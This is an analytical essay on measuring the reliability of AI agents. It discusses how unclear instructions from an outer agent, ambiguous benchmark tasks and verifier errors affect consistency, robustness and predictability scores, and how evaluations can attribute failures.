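In a system with two models, even a random failure can come from the instruction, because the outer agent writes a new one on every run. Suppose each system in the table faces one kind of task, and its outer agent writes a clear instruction with probability *g*. If the developer repeats the whole task three times, all three attempts succeed 46% of the time for both systems. If the developer instead saves each instruction and repeats only the execution, all three attempts succeed for 49% of the first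 system's instructions and 67% of the second's. The rise from 46% to 67% shows that much of the second system's variation comes from what its outer agent writes.

People still have to judge whether the instructions that fail are unclear.

### How a bad instruction affects reliability measures

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups: consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and the airline tasks of τ-bench, running each task five times. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability.

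Their measure of outcome consistency for a task with success rate *p* is

(2*p* − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. If every task succeeds 77% of the time, the score is 0.29. If 77% of tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, it is 1. With only five runs per task, the estimate in the first case would average about 0.43, because a small number of runs often makes a task look more consistent than it is.

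The formula gives a score of 1 to both consistent failure and consistent success. A step whose instruction misleads the executing agent every time therefore scores 1. If the outer agent rewrites the instruction so that the step succeeds four times in five, the score falls to 0.36, although the system has improved. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary because they have more ways to solve a task. Some of the smaller models' consistency may also come from tasks that they fail every time.

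Prompt robustness is the success rate on paraphrased instructions divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, treating "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", for example, as equivalent. The models differed substantially on this measure, while most handled simulated tool failures and altered data formats well. But because the ratio compares two averages, it is still 1 when paraphrasing causes ten tasks that had succeeded to fail and ten that had failed to succeed.

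Defective tasks lower predictability scores. If an agent does something reasonable with an ambiguous request, reports high confidence and then fails because the answer key was based on another reading, it is scored as overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues could observe this because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. On the 26 sound tasks, accuracy was much higher than on the full set, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. For consistency, this is expected, because an agent can fail an impossible task every time.

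### Scoring the work and the result separately

Because an agent can fail a task despite working well, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give each run two scores in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Before it receives the run, their Universal Verifier uses a language model to write criteria from the task description. It then checks each criterion against the most relevant screenshots.

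The *process score* is the number of points the agent earned divided by the number available, excluding criteria that turned out not to apply. The *outcome label* is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

An agent loses process points for problems it can control, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one attempt, but not for problems it can't control, such as a login wall, a sold-out item or a business that has closed. If it finds the right product but can't get past a login wall, it gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

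An agent also loses points only once for an early mistake. In one run, the agent had to find which member of two bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth, since that was the right thing to do with the name it had.

A similar rule would be useful between an outer agent and an executing agent. Suppose the outer agent means the button under the address form but writes "click the Cancel button in the plan panel", and the executing agent does so. The executing agent would get full marks under criteria based on the instruction, but the outcome would fail because the edits would still be there. A high process score with a failed outcome would then suggest a fault in the instruction, the plan or the page. Rosset and colleagues score complete tasks by single agents,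 so this use is untested.

The evaluation compared the outcome labels with human judgments on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by Browserbase annotators. A false positive is a run that the verifier marked as a success but human labellers marked as a failure.

| Verifier | False positives, expert labels | Kappa, expert labels | False positives, Browserbase labels | Kappa, Browserbase labels |
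|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, with GPT-4o | 45% | 0.31 | 60% | 0.13 |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22% | 0.44 | 40% | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 0.64 | 8% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier has a low false-positive rate, but it also failed about a third of the runs that people passed (32% and 31%). Its designers used the 140 expert-labeled runs while developing it, so its agreement on new runs may be lower.

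The Browserbase figures need more caution because the annotators had seen the verifier's verdict and reasons before giving these labels. When they first judged the runs independently, their kappa with the verifier was only 0.39, and the verifier failed 62% of the runs they passed. Kappa between two annotators in that round was 0.57. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore doesn't hold for independent outcome judgments, although it does for process.

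The annotators' first judgments weren't always right. After seeing the verifier's reasons, they changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had judged that the agent succeeded in finding the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, then noticed a cheaper one in the agent's own filtered results. Some changes corrected real oversights like this one, but in others the annotators may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation. If an evaluation publishes only the later labels, readers can't tell how many changes were of each kind.

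A success rate can depend more on the verifier than on the agent. The WebVoyager benchmark's own verifier gave the small model Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%. Of the same runs, 49.0% passed the Universal Verifier's process threshold and 37.9% passed on outcome.

An ambiguous request is hard to classify under this scheme. Rosset and colleagues don't list it among the uncontrollable problems, although the agent didn't write the request. The outcome counts as a success if the agent asks the user to clarify, and as a failure if the agent makes an assumption and the result doesn't match what the user meant. An agent that guesses correctly presumably passes, just as it would with a clear request.

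The outcome label is slightly inconsistent because an agent that stops to ask a question passes, while an agent stopped by a login wall fails, even though both leave the user's task unfinished. Counting completed tasks and justified questions separately would avoid this.

The verifier's error categories include one for tasks that are underspecified or have several valid interpretations or targets. But the published table of error rates covers only the other six categories, so it doesn't show how often ambiguity contributed to failure.

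### When the user's request is vague

When the outer agent writes a vague instruction, it may be faithfully passing on an unclear request from the user.

For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 smartphone requests from 28 people aged 59 to 84 in China. They labelled 17.67% of the requests as clear and explicit. Others described a problem without asking for anything ("The sound is too low, I cannot hear it"), referred to something on the screen ("Add this number to the blacklist") or left out details.

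They then examined all 63 failures of an agent called AutoGLM on the 130 tasks that it performed in live applications.

| Primary cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or capability boundary | 36 | 57.1% |
| Planning or keeping track of the task | 21 | 33.3% |
| Wrong assumptions about the device | 4 | 6.4% |
| Misplaced taps and malformed actions | 2 | 3.2% |

The first category includes runs where the agent answered an indirect request as if it were a general question, or decided what a vague reference meant without enough evidence. It also includes runs where the agent kept searching for a function that the application didn't have, which can happen even when the request is clear. The table doesn't separate these two kinds of runs, so the 57.1% is not the share of failures caused by vague wording.

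A second experiment tests wording more directly. Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 of the requests as short, explicit instructions and ran two agents on both versions. These are the numbers of tasks that succeeded:

| Original request | Tasks | AutoGLM, original | AutoGLM, rewritten | Qwen3-VL-Flash, original | Qwen3-VL-Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
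| All other kinds | 82 | 32 | 52 | 20 | 39 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 61 | 23 | 46 |

Rewriting the requests helped both agents a great deal. But it also helped when the requests were already clear, so part of the improvement came from wording that suited the agents better. Some rewrites may have added details the user never gave.

The original columns could mislead anyone estimating *e*₁ and *e*₀. AutoGLM succeeded on 28% of the clear requests and 39% of the others, and Qwen3-VL-Flash on 17% and 24%. Clear wording is very unlikely to have made the tasks harder. With only 18 clear requests, the difference may be due to chance, or the clear requests may have been for harder tasks. Comparing clear and unclear instructions is much more convincing when both are for the same task on the same screen.

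The results also show how much prompt robustness depends on which version counts as the original. If the older adults' wording is the original, AutoGLM's ratio is 61/37, which the cap reduces to a perfect score of 1. If the explicit wording is the original, the ratio is 0.61.

An evaluation can at least record that the user's side was at fault. τ-bench tests customer-service agents in conversation with a simulated user. Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, includes a tool in its *tau bench* software that labels each fault as the user's, the agent's or the environment's. The tool then classifies the fault as a partly completed goal, a wrong tool, a wrong argument or an unintended action. A language model does both steps, and Sierra warns in the documentation that the model may be wrong. The tool assigns each fault to only one party, so it has no obvious way to record a vague request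 that the agent also handled badly.

### Whether to remove ambiguous tasks

Some researchers remove ambiguous tasks from benchmarks because they can't be scored fairly. If "click Cancel" fits two buttons and the answer key accepts one, the score partly measures luck. The effect can be large. An agent that solved all 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench and none of the other 24 would score only 52% on the full set. The top score was 83.1% on one copy of Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the sound tasks and 58.4% on a copy of its page for all 50. The copies have different dates and the leading agents may differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect exactly.

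The argument for keeping ambiguous tasks is that real users write them. If Zhan and colleagues had kept only clear and explicit requests, their benchmark would have shrunk from 249 tasks to 44 and no longer represented its intended users. An agent could do well on those 44 tasks and still be of little use to someone who says the sound is too low.

The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Many requests that look ambiguous on their own are clear in context. For example, a user of Ye and colleagues' assistant who said "select the cheapest one" had a list of prices on the screen. Removing such a task would remove a fair test of whether the agent can use context. Where several clicks would satisfy the user, Ye and colleagues accept any of them, which also avoids the problem of an answer key that allows only one.

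In other tasks, the instruction and the answer key contradict each other, and these need correcting regardless of one's view on ambiguity. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, changed 28 tasks. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests required Spark SQL. After the changes, every task had at least one success. Sierra also describes community fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in its τ-bench. Barres, the first author of that benchmark's previous version, dates the release with these fixes to March 2026. Scores from before and after such changes aren't comparable.

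When neither the screen nor the conversation can settle what a request means, the agent should ask or stop. A benchmark can score these responses fairly only if it allows them. ElderBench gives an agent one request and no chance to reply, and counts a run as successful only if the agent finishes the task. Zhan and colleagues recommend that agents ask for clarification when a request is incomplete, but an agent that did so in their benchmark would fail.

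The better policy is to correct contradictory tasks and keep vague ones, reporting the vague ones separately with a score for justified questions. This takes more work than deletion because people have to decide whether each task is contradictory or vague, and existing labels often aren't enough to tell. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) audited 50 unsuccessful runs on WebArena Verified, a checked version of the WebArena benchmark. Nine had problems with the agent's output format or interface, and four had too little evidence. The labels for the remaining 37 were too coarse to determine how common each kind of failure was.

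### What an evaluation should publish

In a constructed example, a system gets 770 of 1,000 delegated steps right. The executing agent has orders to choose the most relevant element and to stop only if nothing fits. People who haven't seen the result judge each instruction, and the evaluation publishes this table:

| Instruction | Steps | Right element | Wrong element | Stopped and reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
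| Clear | 700 | 670 | 25 | 5 |
| Unclear | 240 | 60 | 130 | 50 |
| Judges could not decide | 60 | 40 | 18 | 2 |

The agent succeeds on 96% of the clear instructions and 25% of the unclear ones. The 60 successes on unclear instructions belong in the table because they are lucky guesses that may not happen again. The column for stops matters because the agent was right to stop on all 50 of the unclear instructions where it did so if nothing on the screen fitted them, yet each stop lowers the 77% score.

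Suppose the agent also broke its orders in 45 of the 130 wrong clicks after unclear instructions, for example by clicking a substitute for an absent element. The 230 failures then divide as follows:

| Fault | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 135 | 59% |
| Execution only | 30 | 13% |
| Both | 45 | 20% |
| Undecided | 20 | 9% |

If the evaluators had to blame every failure on either the instructions or the execution, the share blamed on instructions could be anything from 59% to 87%, depending on how they classified the joint and undecided cases.

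Some benchmarks attribute each failure to only one side. *AgentWebBench* (2026) studies a user agent that gets information from other agents, each representing a website. For search and recommendation tasks, it attributes each wrong answer to either the user agent or the website agents, depending on whether the user agent contacted the right sites. This rule is easy to apply and reproduce, but it doesn't account for cases where the user agent contacted the wrong site and the right site's agent would have failed anyway.

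The benchmark in *POIROT* (2026) can record joint failures because it represents each failure as a list with a one or a zero for every agent. A failure shared by an outer agent and an executing agent would be (1, 1). A diagnosis counts as correct only if the whole list matches. The researchers inserted the faults themselves, so they know the right answers. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) labels 263 natural failures instead. Each gets a primary label for the earliest mistake that explains the result, and secondary labels when separate evidence supports them.

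The more failures are left without an assigned cause, the less certain each cause's share is. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, has a model name the cause of each failure or leave it blank if the evidence is insufficient, and a person reviews the uncertain cases. Of 1,505 failures, 1,263 received a label. If one cause accounted for half of the labeled failures, its share of all failures could be anywhere from 42% to 58%, depending on how many of the unlabeled ones it also caused.

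Each undecided case should also be recorded with the reason it is undecided. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming an agent, and naming the missing observation when the cause stays unresolved. For a delegated click, that might be "no record of the page before the click", so the developer knows what to log next time. Evaluator errors should have their own label as well. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes the evaluator among nine possible sources of failure, along with the simulated human, and lets a case stay contested when two source systems have conflicting records of what happened.

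An evaluation should report annotator agreement separately for whether the instruction was clear and for who was at fault, since people may agree on one and not the other. Annotators should give their labels before seeing any automatic verdict. If they later revise their labels, the evaluation should publish both sets and the number of changes in each direction.
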